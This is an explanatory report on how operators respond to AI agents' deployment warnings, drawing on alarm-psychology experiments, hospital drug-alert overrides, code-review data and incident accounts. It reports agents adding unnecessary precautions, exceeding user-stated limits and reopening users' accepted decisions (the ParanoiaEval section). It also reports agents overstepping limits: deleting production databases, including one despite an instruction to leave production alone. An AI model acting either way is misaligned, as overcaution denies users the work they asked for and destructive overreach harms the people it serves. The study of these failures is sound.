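Psychologists use the term "cry-wolf effect" for people's weaker response to warnings after false alarms. It differs from habituation, which repetition alone can cause even when the warnings are correct. The main experiments date from the 1980s to 2014, before AI agents existed, and mostly used lights, tones or spoken signals that came without explanations.

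Breznitz, whose book *Cry Wolf* appeared in 1984, studied people who expected an electric shock. In one design, participants received three warnings over three minutes and could protect themselves at any point before the shock. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz thought the timing of this decision might explain how fear and protective action are related, and used instructions to change it in the next experiment. If operators also decide this early, a later warning may come after they have made up their minds, though they face a very different kind of threat.

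Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding computer task and interrupted it with aircraft cockpit alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering about a quarter of the alarms when about a quarter were true. The rest answered all of the alarms or none. Bliss (1993) reported in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also changed response rates, but only modestly.

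Matching, or answering alarms at the rate they prove true, is a poor strategy for people who can't tell true alarms from false ones. When a quarter of the alarms are true, someone who answers a random quarter of them makes the right choice 62.5% of the time, while someone who ignores them all is right 75% of the time. If a missed fault does far more harm than a needless stop, it is better to answer them all. It makes sense to treat identical alarms the same way in both cases.

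Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range of precision, from 10% to 90%. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. When an alarm reported a faulty product, they had to decide whether to rework the container without being able to check whether the alarm was right. By the second half of the experiment, students whose alarms had a precision of 10% responded to about 16% of them, while those whose alarms had a precision of 70% or 90% responded to almost all. Of the 35 students whose alarms had a precision of 50% or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. Another 16 responded to some and ignored others, and Manzey and colleagues think they were reluctant to dismiss alarms altogether.

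Another 80 students could check each alarm against reliable data, which took about eight seconds and kept them from their other task. These students almost never ignored an alarm. Even at a precision of 10%, they checked nearly every alarm and made the right decision for 98% of them. At 70% precision they were right only 82% of the time, partly because they more often trusted the alarm without checking it. Because of the extra checking, students whose alarms had a precision of 50% or less completed about 61 orders in their other task, compared with about 75 in the first experiment.

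In a third experiment, a check took about 14 seconds, and still only 3 of 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alarms. A fourth experiment added another task, and the heavier workload affected how people handled the alarms. An on-call engineer with several problems at once is probably in a situation closest to the fourth experiment. Even so, the results suggest that people ignore unreliable alarms largely because they have no practical way to check them. If so, a team that cannot make its agent more precise may still gain a lot by making its warnings quick to check.

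False alarms may also change what people do when there is no warning. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer (2004) distinguished compliance, which is acting when a warning appears, from reliance, which is taking no precautions when none appears. In principle, compliance should depend on how often warnings are correct, and reliance on how often there is no hazard when no warning appears.

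*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) tested whether people treat reliance and compliance separately. The researchers asked 60 students to look for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image, a red cue indicated that the digit was present or a green cue that it was absent. Changing how often the green cues were right had little effect on compliance with the red cues. But when only 75% of the red cues were right, the students stopped relying on the green ones as well, even though 90% of those were right. When 95% of the red cues were right, they did rely on the green ones. In every group, the students would have done better by always following the cues.

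Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared false alarms with missed failures. Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Over 80 trials, the gauge showed 40 failures. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded 32 times when nothing had failed. The fourth group's alarm sounded only for real failures but missed 32 of them.

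Students without an alarm took 0.82 seconds on average to report a failure, and those with the perfect alarm took 0.42 seconds. Students whose alarm missed some failures took 0.88 seconds, but those whose alarm sometimes went off falsely took 1.91 seconds, more than twice as long as students with no alarm. The false-alarm group was also worse at telling failures from normal readings. They probably took longer because they checked the gauge after each alarm, since they agreed with 93% of the true alarms and only 35% of the false ones. Even while the alarm was silent, they followed the target less well than the perfect-alarm group, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. These problems arose even though 56% of their alarms were true, compared with 15.5% in the deployment example.

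Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more damage than misses. That conclusion fits a task in which both errors are equally harmful, but a single missed fault that empties the customer table could easily do more harm than 32 false alarms. The study also had only about eight students in each group. The evidence that false alarms make people less willing to trust that no alarm means no fault is mixed, because students in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment continued to rely on the green light when most of the red ones were false.

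Unlike these alarms, an agent can give its reasons and answer questions. This should make its warnings easier to check and could make its false alarms easier to forgive. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing on disaster warnings, advises that openness from the agencies that issue warnings can reduce skepticism. But a fluent explanation can make a false alarm more convincing, and the older experiments cannot show which effect would be stronger.

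### Agents that take unnecessary precautions

Some false alarms come from agents that lack information about production, which the section on incomplete environments covers. Others come from agents that have the relevant fact and take precautions anyway. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this second kind of caution with a benchmark released in October.

They examined 18,922 real sessions with coding agents and identified 44 situations in which agents guarded against a risk more than the evidence justified. From these they built 200 pairs of programming tasks. The two versions of each task differ in a single fact that makes a precaution unnecessary. For example, the project might state that a program can regenerate a file, which makes a backup unnecessary. The fact always describes the situation and is never an instruction such as "do not make a backup", so the agent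 has to draw the conclusion itself.

Luo and colleagues ran eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI on these tasks, for a total of 9,600 runs. When the fact was present, between 11.2% and 58.7% of runs included an unnecessary precaution, depending on the model. The average was 24.2%, compared with 48.4% when the fact was missing or reversed. The agents therefore responded to the evidence, but it reduced the rate of precautions by only about half.

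Agents responded much more to a limit stated by the user than to being told that someone else was already responsible for a check. When the user stated a limit, such as how many times to run a test, agents exceeded it in 26.4% of runs. Without a stated limit, they exceeded the same amount of checking in 78.5% of runs. For one model, the difference was 68.7 percentage points. Agents repeated work that belonged to an automated test system or a human reviewer in 20.9% of runs, almost as often as when nobody else had the job (21.8%).

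Luo and colleagues suggest that models have learned to check their work thoroughly and keep checking after it stops helping, though they did not test this explanation. The effect of a stated limit is consistent with it, because a model can always run another test and the task itself does not indicate when to stop. Models that completed more tasks did not consistently take fewer unnecessary precautions. Claude Opus 5 completed 95.8% of its tasks and had the highest rate of unnecessary precautions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 90.3% and had the lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed the most tasks, fell in between. Eight models are too few to establish whether skill and caution are related.

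To measure the effect of unnecessary precautions, Luo and colleagues asked 20 experienced developers to rate 800 runs, all of which had completed the task. The developers did not know which model had produced each run or whether the benchmark had marked it as overcautious. They would have accepted the output as it was in 78% of runs without an unnecessary precaution but only 38% of runs with one, and their satisfaction fell from 3.85 to 2.58 on a five-point scale. They were most dissatisfied with agents that had exceeded a stated limit, accepting only 28% of those outputs. An ordinary test of whether the code works would miss nearly all of this, because 92.7% of the runs with unnecessary precautions still passed.

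Most of these precautions were extra tests, checks and backups rather than warnings, so the benchmark does not measure how often agents raise false alarms about deployments. It comes closest in tasks where the user had already accepted a risk, for example by deciding to delete something. Agents reopened or worked around such decisions in 19.3% of runs, sometimes by asking the user to confirm again. The rate ranged from 5.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 70.7% for Opus 5. A repeated request for confirmation is a restated warning in the sense used above. It interrupts the developer, which is justified only if the agent has found something that the developer did not know when making the decision.

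## Why operators override warnings, and how often they are right

An operator who has read and understood a warning may still go ahead because a deadline is close, a delay would be expensive, or the operator knows something the agent does not. The operator may also consider who will take the blame, how easily the change can be undone, and how often the agent has been wrong. Researchers have studied some of these motives, but others are supported mostly by argument.

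### Deadlines and the cost of delay

Developers report pressure to approve changes quickly. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more. Of those asked, 41% felt pressure to review faster at least half the time. This pressure was more frequent than before AI-assisted coding for 42% and less frequent for 13%. One interviewee said of colleagues in a rush that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Thirty-five percent said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to.

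Newman and colleagues provide good evidence that deadline pressure exists, and their interviews link it to shallower reviews. But they did not count overrides, so the claim that deadlines lead people to override correct warnings is plausible but only an inference.

Delay can distort an operator's decision even without a deadline. The operator has to deal with a delay immediately, by restarting builds and answering comments, whereas the loss from an outage is uncertain and falls mostly on customers and the employer. Suppose the operator at the online shop weighs the full $500 cost of a postponed deployment but only a tenth of the cost of an outage. At a precision of 15.5%, the shop would want the operator to stop for any fault costing more than about $3,200, but this operator would stop only for one costing more than about $32,000. The one-tenth share is invented, so this is an argument rather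 than a finding. An operator who would be fired for an outage but never criticized for a delay would have the opposite bias and stop too often.

### Knowledge that the agent lacks

There is better evidence that people override agents because of local knowledge. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, collected 54,713 review comments that Copilot, Cursor and Codex had made on public Python projects. They read 470 discussions in which a developer had replied to an agent's comment without marking it as resolved. In 64 of these, the developer explained that the code met a project-specific need the agent could not see. In 37, the behavior the agent flagged was intentional, and in 12 the code already dealt with the problem. In another 67, the developers said the agent was simply wrong.

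Interviewees in the survey by Newman and colleagues described the same gap. One said that in older code that mixes new and outdated patterns, an AI tool often cannot identify which to follow.

These are developers' own explanations, and Cynthia and colleagues did not test whether the developers were right. Only about 7% of the unresolved comments received any reply, so the discussions probably overrepresent developers who had a reason to give. Local knowledge can also be out of date. An operator may remember that a colleague rewrote the invoicing program to stop reading the fax column but not know that the new version never reached production.

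### Blame and the chance to undo a change

Fear of blame could make an operator either less or more likely to override a warning. Someone who overrides a recorded warning and causes an outage will find the decision hard to defend, while colleagues soon forget a needless delay. That would discourage overrides, including sound ones. But if managers ask every week why releases are late and never ask about warnings, the operator has more reason to override them.

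The only evidence close to this argument about incentives comes from interviews. One reviewer told Newman and colleagues that people can now tell an author "it's the AI that's complaining about your code", and that the author can likewise claim not to know why the AI wrote it. Another felt that responsibility had shifted from authors to reviewers. These remarks show that AI changes how people talk about responsibility, but they don't show how blame affects people's decisions about warnings.

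An operator who can restore the previous version within a minute has less to lose from a fault, so more overrides are justified. There is indirect evidence that people accept more risk when they expect to contain the harm. Practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues were more willing to grant an agent permission in an isolated environment, and doctors who override drug alerts often give "will monitor" as their reason. Neither case shows whether operators correctly judge how easily they can undo a deployment, which may take more than restoring the old program if, for example, the deployment deleted a database column.

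### How an agent's past errors affect trust

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on losing trust in a machine's advice. The title refers to people's tendency to prefer a human forecaster to a more accurate algorithm.

In the first of their five studies, 361 people acted as admissions officers at a business school. They predicted how well real students had done, using details from the students' applications. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Before the main task, some participants saw how accurate 15 of the model's predictions were, some saw the results of 15 of their own, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

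The model was more accurate in all five studies. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and 90–97% larger when they ranked US states by airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Even people who saw the model and the human side by side were less likely to choose the model, although 83% of them had seen it do better.

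People also judged the model's errors differently from the human's. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Seeing the human's errors, which were larger, significantly reduced confidence in the human in only one of the four studies that tested this. After seeing the model err, people were about equally confident in the model and the human, but most still chose the human.

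An operator who has seen an agent give a false alarm may trust it less. Some loss of trust is reasonable, because a false alarm is evidence that the agent's precision is low. Algorithm aversion means losing more trust than the evidence justifies.

An especially important difference between the experiment and a deployment is that participants had no information the model lacked, so choosing their own predictions over the model's was a mistake on average. An operator often does have information the agent lacks. Participants also had to make one choice for all ten predictions, whereas an operator can judge each warning separately and ask the agent for its reasons.

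Later work suggests that control over the result reduces the aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A developer has this kind of control over an agent's review comment, and can accept half of it or fix the problem another way. A warning that offers only "stop" or "continue" gives an operator less control.

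Most developers now seem to respond to errors in AI code review by checking the tool's work, which also fits poorly with the idea that people abandon a tool once they see it make mistakes. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 82% of developers had used AI for code review, and 80% of these used it at least half the time. Asked how they had responded to AI-generated comments, 89% said they had checked whether comments were valid and 56% had dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones, but only 4% mostly ignored them. Their company encourages experiments with AI, which may explain some of this.

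### Drug alerts in hospitals

Researchers have studied overrides most thoroughly in hospitals. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn of an allergy, a dangerous combination or an unsuitable dose. The doctor can usually override the alert and give a reason, which auditors can later compare with the patient's record and medical guidelines.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of such alerts. Across the studies, doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and auditors judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. Doctors' most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. The second reason draws on local knowledge, much as an operator might know that a storage folder is no longer in use.

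One study in the review, by Nanji and colleagues, covers outpatient prescribing from 2009 to 2011 and shows how little an override rate reveals on its own:

| What the alert was about | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| An allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| The patient's kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |
| An interaction between two drugs | 60.2% | 12% |
| The patient's age | 79.0% | 39% |
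| A duplicate prescription | 28.6% | 82% |
| A drug outside the approved list | 85.0% | 57% |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate. But if the audited overrides were typical, about 6% of all allergy alerts and about 69% of all kidney alerts led to an inappropriate override, a difference that a hospital would miss if it looked only at override rates.

The hospital could safely have shown fewer allergy alerts, because most of them interrupted doctors for no benefit. But most of the kidney alerts were worth heeding, so it would have been a mistake to remove them just because doctors ignored them.

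Audit results depend heavily on the criteria used. Auditors within a study usually agreed closely, but across studies the share of interaction-alert overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which the review includes, doctors accepted 40% of 24,849 interaction alerts, and auditors judged 68.2% of 496 overrides appropriate. That is far above the 12% in the table for the same kind of alert in the same years. The 496 overrides came from the 62 providers who overrode most often, so they may not represent other providers' overrides.

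Mistaken overrides can injure people. Poly and colleagues report that adverse drug effects increased with inappropriate overrides in all five studies in the review that examined harm. Correctly overriding false alarms may contribute to mistaken overrides. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, false alarms can make overriding habitual, so doctors also miss alerts that could prevent harm.

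### AI code-review comments

The reported share of AI code-review comments that developers act on ranges from under 1% to over 70%. Much of this variation comes from what researchers count. According to *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026), recent studies at companies differ mainly in which outcome they treat as evidence that a comment was useful.

In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) used the strict method of checking whether code later changed in the way a review comment asked. They compared four AI tools with human reviewers in the same projects. The tools were built on models such as GPT-4, which are now far out of date. Many of the tools' comments gave developers little to act on, and about 40% of those from the most popular tool contained no specific suggestion.

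Google's AutoCommenter tool checks code against the company's written best practices. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) estimates how many of the tool's comments developers resolved by changing the code. Developers gave explicit feedback, such as a thumbs up or down, on only about 10% of its comments in code review, similar to the rate for Google's other automated analyses. Developers therefore normally don't give explicit feedback on automated comments, and their silence is poor evidence of whether they agreed.

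Cynthia and colleagues counted how often someone marked a GitHub comment thread as resolved. The appliance maker Beko reported the share of automated comments that were resolved, a figure Alenezi (2026) cites in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*.

| Source | What counts as acting on a comment | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | The code changed as the comment asked | 0.9–19.2% for four AI tools, 60% for people |
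| *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* | A later code change resolved the comment | About 40% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marked the thread as resolved | Copilot 72.9%, Cursor 67.2%, Codex 54.8% |
| Beko, cited by Alenezi | The company counted the comment as resolved | 73.8% |

The higher figures in the lower rows do not prove that developers have become more willing to follow AI advice, because people can mark comments as resolved just to clear the list, without fixing anything. Alenezi also points out that a later change may bring back a fixed problem while the thread stays resolved. Conversely, in 114 of the 470 unresolved discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read, the developer had accepted the agent's suggestion but had not marked the thread as resolved.

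### What these rates can tell a deployment team

A team that runs production systems can use the hospitals' method. It could take a random sample of overrides, ask engineers who were not involved to judge each one by what the operator could have known, and report the results separately for each kind of warning. This would show whether people are ignoring warnings about database deletions or only dismissing poor warnings about help pages.

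The percentages themselves do not apply to deployment warnings. A drug alert concerns one patient, whom the doctor can often examine and monitor, whereas a bad deployment can affect every customer within minutes. Most review comments are also much easier to act on than a warning against deployment. Among the Copilot comments that developers resolved, only 18.1% concerned functional defects, while 19.8% concerned documentation, where fixing a sentence takes a minute. Following a deployment warning may mean canceling a release, which could make people heed these warnings less often than review comments, though the higher stakes could have the opposite effect.

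### Amazon's retail outages in March 2026

An operator can also make the opposite mistake and follow an agent that is wrong, as happened at Amazon's online store. The store had four high-severity incidents in one week in March, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). During one six-hour incident, shoppers could not check out or see prices and account information.

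In a statement, Amazon disputed press reports that AI-written code had caused several outages. It said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless called the cause "unrelated to AI", saying that an engineering team had made a "user error" and that Amazon's systems had failed to contain the damage.

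An internal briefing note seen by the Financial Times gave AI a larger role. It described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected a large part of the system. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reported that the note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The note also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". Roytburg writes that the reference to AI-assisted changes disappeared from the note before the meeting, citing the Financial Times, which had viewed both versions.

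The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because the briefing note covered incidents over several months, while Amazon's statement concerned outages in one week. The published reports do not show whether the deletion corrected a mistake or softened an embarrassing admission.

Accounts also differ on what Amazon did next. Ars Technica reported that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes, and Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* repeats this as fact, but Amazon says it introduced no such requirement. Neither Amazon nor Roytburg identifies which of the four incidents involved the inaccurate advice, so there is no basis for attributing the six-hour outage to that advice.

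It is hard to call the incident "unrelated to AI" when the engineer was acting on an AI tool's advice. But Amazon has a point about its systems, since a colleague who had read the same outdated wiki could have given the same advice, and the change would have done the same damage. Amazon also called the incident a "user error", which attributes the mistake to its staff and suggests that following an AI tool's advice offers little protection from blame.

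This case shows why a low override rate is not a goal in itself. The engineer followed the tool's advice, so a count of overrides would not have revealed the problem. A high rate can also reflect good judgment. In the earlier example of 116 warnings with a precision of 15.5%, an operator who judged every warning correctly would override 98 of them, or 84%. Rewarding operators for overriding less would encourage them to stop sound deployments.

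It is unclear how common this kind of excessive trust is. An unnamed Amazon engineer told Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". Data from public projects, however, show that reviews of agents' code have become more common. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agent-written pull requests merged without any review fell from over 50% in the early part of the study to about 12% by February 2026. For code written by people, the share was about 14%. These figures do not measure how carefully reviewers read the code.

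### Losing practice with routine incidents

To recognize bad advice, an operator has to know how the system normally behaves and fails. In *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, Kalache (2026) argues that engineers build this knowledge by handling routine incidents, which agents increasingly resolve for them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial automation in 1983. Automation takes over routine work, so operators get less practice but remain responsible for the unusual cases it cannot handle.

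The argument also applies to warnings. Suppose an agent at the online shop has dealt with every full disk and slow database query for a year. One night it warns that restarting the database will lose orders. An engineer who has restarted that database many times may know whether this is plausible, but one who has never done so has to trust the agent or guess, and could override a correct warning or obey a false one.

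Kalache supports this with reasoning and examples, not data on engineers. One example is TransAsia Airways Flight 235, whose crew misidentified a problem with one engine. The plane crashed 117 seconds after the first warning. The crash shows how hard it can be to interpret a warning under pressure, but Kalache does not show that a lack of practice caused the crew's mistake. As a remedy, Kalache recommends training engineers with simulated outages, and works for Rootly, a company that has helped create them.

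Kalache predicts that AI will shorten the average incident but that complex incidents will take much longer to resolve. This would not by itself prove that engineers have lost skill. Once agents resolve the easier cases, those that reach engineers will be harder on average and would take longer even if engineers were as capable as before.

The survey by Newman and colleagues offers some related evidence from code review. Half of the developers surveyed said that review had become less valuable for learning new ways to code, while 28% disagreed. When asked whether it had become less valuable for keeping up their understanding of the codebase, 43% agreed and 38% disagreed, a difference that could be due to chance. The survey recorded opinions about learning and did not measure skill. A more direct test would give engineers with and without recent practice the same simulated incidents, include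 both correct and incorrect warnings from an agent, and compare how well each group distinguished the correct warnings from the incorrect ones.

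## How incomplete environments mislead agents and operators

An AI agent has to judge a deployment from the files, credentials, records and measurements it can reach, without the unwritten knowledge of an engineer who has restarted the database many times. When these sources are incomplete or out of date, even careful reasoning can end in a false alarm, a missed danger or a wrong action, such as deleting live data that the agent took for a test copy. The operator may know no more than the agent, having only the same files or the agent's summary of them.

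Four gaps of this kind recur in accounts of agents' mistakes:

| Gap | What happens | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| No record of existing infrastructure | The agent treats running systems as absent, or cannot tell which ones matter | Wrong action, sometimes a false alarm |
| A staging environment unlike production | A change fails only in staging, or works only there | False alarm or missed danger |
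| Settings that point at production | A command meant for test data reaches live data | Wrong action |
| Links from a test copy to real files | Deleting the copy deletes the originals | Wrong action |

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of incidents in which an agent's own action caused harm. In 72 of these the harm was real, not part of a demonstration or test, and 62 of those involved no attacker. The most common cause, with 23 incidents, was a wrong target. This category covers acting on the wrong environment, database or path, but also paying the wrong person or amount, so not all 23 involved confusion about the environment.

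Such errors seem to be rare in everyday use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, puts wrong paths, wrong targets and similar errors at 2.87% of the problems it found, the smallest category. Agents corrected about a fifth of them without help, often because an error message exposed the mistake. This is compatible with the public reports, because a command sent to the wrong place usually fails, and people write reports about the few that succeed.

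### Terraform and its record of what exists

HashiCorp's Terraform builds infrastructure from configuration files, in which engineers describe the servers, databases and networks they want (*Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, 2025). Terraform creates these resources in the cloud and writes a state file that lists each resource it manages, with details such as its ID. The cloud has no central list of its own, so Terraform depends on the state file to match the configuration to what is already running.

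Three Terraform commands use the state file. "Plan" works out which changes would make the infrastructure match its description, "apply" makes those changes, and "destroy" deletes everything the file lists. If the file is missing, Terraform plans to create everything again, even though it is all still running. If the file lists resources the operator didn't mean to delete, "destroy" deletes those too.

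A record can also be wrong. *RIVA* (2026) describes how infrastructure drifts from its description when engineers make emergency repairs by hand, when automatic scaling changes a setting, or when a fault during creation goes unreported. Suppose an engineer at the online shop raised the database's connection limit by hand during an outage. An agent that reads only the configuration files still finds the old limit and may warn that a harmless change will exceed it.

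False alarms can also occur when relevant facts were never recorded. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team whose agents twice deleted a table from a production database. Both tables were temporary, and the developer had just created them and meant to rebuild them. The commands alone looked destructive, so a monitor with access to nothing else could reasonably have raised an alarm.

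Sometimes the record exists but the agent does not check it. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) covers 547 failures that users of coding tools reported on GitHub. In one, a developer asked Claude Code to set up infrastructure on Microsoft's Azure cloud for a small development dataset. The agent did not check what already existed, and it created duplicate services and an expensive database without warning the developer. The developer found out six months later from a bill of $2,400 for something that should have cost about $30.

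### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Alexey Grigorev teaches Terraform and runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses on data and machine learning. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026), he described how an agent deleted the courses' database. He added details in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

In February 2026, Grigorev was moving the website of a new project to AWS. He already used Terraform to run the course platform there, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Claude Code advised him to keep the new project separate, but he added it to the existing Terraform setup so the two could share a private network, which he thought would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

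At about 10 p.m. on Thursday, February 26, Grigorev started deploying from a new computer. He had assumed that the state file was in shared online storage, but it was still on his old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the course platform and planned to create about a hundred resources, when Grigorev expected five or six. He had turned off Claude Code's permission checks, so the agent was already applying the plan as he took this in. He stopped it and asked why there were so many resources, but Terraform had created some duplicates by then.

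Grigorev told the agent to identify the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. According to the interview, he also told it not to touch production and to show him the list first. Meanwhile, he copied his Terraform folder, including the real state file, from the old computer. Thinking the cleanup had finished, he pointed the agent to the archived folder to compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive, and the old state file replaced the new one without Grigorev noticing. The working state file now listed the whole course platform.

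The agent was having trouble deleting the remaining duplicates one at a time. It proposed running "terraform destroy", which it called "cleaner and simpler". This seemed logical to Grigorev because Terraform had created the duplicates, and he let the command run. At about 11 p.m. the command deleted the course platform's database, network, servers and load balancers.

Grigorev expected only a short outage because AWS saved a snapshot of the database every night at 2 a.m., but the snapshots had disappeared along with the database. Around midnight he upgraded his support contract, which added about 10% to his AWS costs, and received an answer in about 40 minutes. AWS still had a snapshot that he could not see in his account, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

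### Why Grigorev went ahead

Grigorev overrode the agent's advice to keep the projects separate, and his reason was cost. Nothing in either account suggests warning fatigue at this point. He had read and understood the advice, and could later explain why he rejected it.

Whether the decision was reasonable depends on how much risk the separation would have removed. Separation would have cost at most about $120 a year. If losing the course platform for a day cost $10,000 (an invented figure), separation would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of such a loss by 1.2 percentage points. It probably would have done so, because an agent was running infrastructure commands without permission checks. The override was therefore probably a mistake, even given what Grigorev knew at the time. In his defense, he recalls being advised only that a new project should have its own Terraform project.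 Neither account mentions the agent explaining what could go wrong, and neither Grigorev nor the agent had yet found that the state file was missing.

Following the advice would very likely have prevented the deletion. A new Terraform project starts with an empty state file, so the plan would have listed only the new site's resources. There would have been no duplicates to clean up, and destroying the new project would not have affected the course platform.

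Grigorev does not say why he turned off the permission checks. Fatigue could have contributed, since many people turn them off to avoid the prompts.

Letting the destroy command run was a different kind of mistake. The agent proposed the step itself and gave no warning, so Grigorev was accepting bad advice rather than overriding good advice. He blames himself and not Claude, and says he would never have unpacked the production state file and then run "destroy" by hand. That is plausible, because he understood the danger of the combination but did not see that the agent had changed the file. The agent did not connect the change with the danger. Grigorev may also be too kind to the agent, which had an instruction to leave production alone and had unpacked the archive itself.

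Agents often fail to connect the output they read with the hazard it reveals. Wang and colleagues used a language model to examine 164 sessions in which two AI models had caused harm in reconstructions of real incidents. The agent had already read output that revealed the hazard in 64 of the sessions, but it did not name the hazard before acting in any of the 164.

The researchers also recreated the Terraform deletion with an old state file, and the agents did better there. Two current models, each run in both a commercial coding product and the researchers' own test program, caused no harm in 12 sessions. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because agents that made the mistake in one session out of ten would still have a 28% chance of completing 12 sessions without it. The recreation may also have been easier than the real incident, since public reports of such deletions usually leave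 out much of the conversation that led up to them.

### Where another control would have stopped the loss

A different control at any of several moments would have changed the outcome:

| Moment | Control | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The new site joins the existing setup | A separate Terraform project | "Destroy" cannot reach the course platform |
| Grigorev changes computers | A state file in shared storage | The plan lists a handful of new resources, not a hundred |
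| The agent applies the plan | A pause for approval after planning | Grigorev cancels before any duplicates exist |
| The agent unpacks the archive | A separate folder for old files | The working state file still lists only the duplicates |
| The agent runs "destroy" | Deletion protection, or credentials that cannot delete the database | The database survives |
| The snapshots disappear | A copy that does not depend on the database | The database is lost, but recovery is faster |

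Some of these controls need an attentive operator, and there is some reason to think a pause would have worked here. Grigorev realized something was wrong with the first plan just from its length. Terraform normally lists what it is about to delete and waits for a "yes", and a list that included the course database might have alarmed him too. His timeline describes an "auto-approve" command, which skips that step.

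A separate project or deletion protection works even if nobody notices a problem at 11 p.m. Grigorev has since adopted both. He also moved the state file to shared storage, and wrote after the incident that he now reviews every plan and runs every destructive command himself. In the interview, he argues that an agent should have no way to reach production in serious systems, because a capable agent can find another way to do what a blocked command would have done.

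### When staging differs from production

A staging environment may hold less data than production, run different software versions, or lack connections to other systems. If the effect of a change depends on one of these differences, a test in staging gives the wrong result.

An incomplete environment can cause an agent to raise false alarms or miss real dangers. Suppose the online shop's staging database is a copy from last year and lacks the table of discount codes, which production has. Every change that uses the table fails in staging, so the agent falsely warns each time that the change will break the checkout. Now suppose staging holds 1,000 orders and production holds 20 million. A search through all the orders finishes instantly in staging, so the agent finds nothing wrong, but the same search overloads the production database. The AI-written query at Grafana Labs that worked in staging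 and then broke production was a missed danger of this kind.

Al Hasan and Biswas describe a case in which a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live service on Cloudflare, a company that runs customers' programs on its own network. The agent added a software library without checking that it would work there. The code needed a component that Cloudflare's system did not have, and the service crashed and stayed down until the developer restored the earlier version.

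A more capable agent may ask how staging differs from production before it trusts a test, but it can find out only if someone has written the differences down or given it a safe way to look at production. An agent with no access to production cannot delete anything there, but it has to rely on staging without checking it against production. Read-only access would let the agent check some of the differences, though it may also expose customers' data to the agent.

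### Settings that point at production

Programs usually find their database through a setting that holds an address and a password. A test command that is harmless when the address belongs to a test database is destructive when it belongs to the live one, and the command looks identical in both cases.

Wang and colleagues tested this by reconstructing a 2025 incident in which an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change production. In their version, a user reports a broken search function in a demonstration program. The project's tests begin by recreating a table, and a setting directs them to the production database. An agent that fixes the search and runs "make test" to check its work therefore wipes 1,206 live records.

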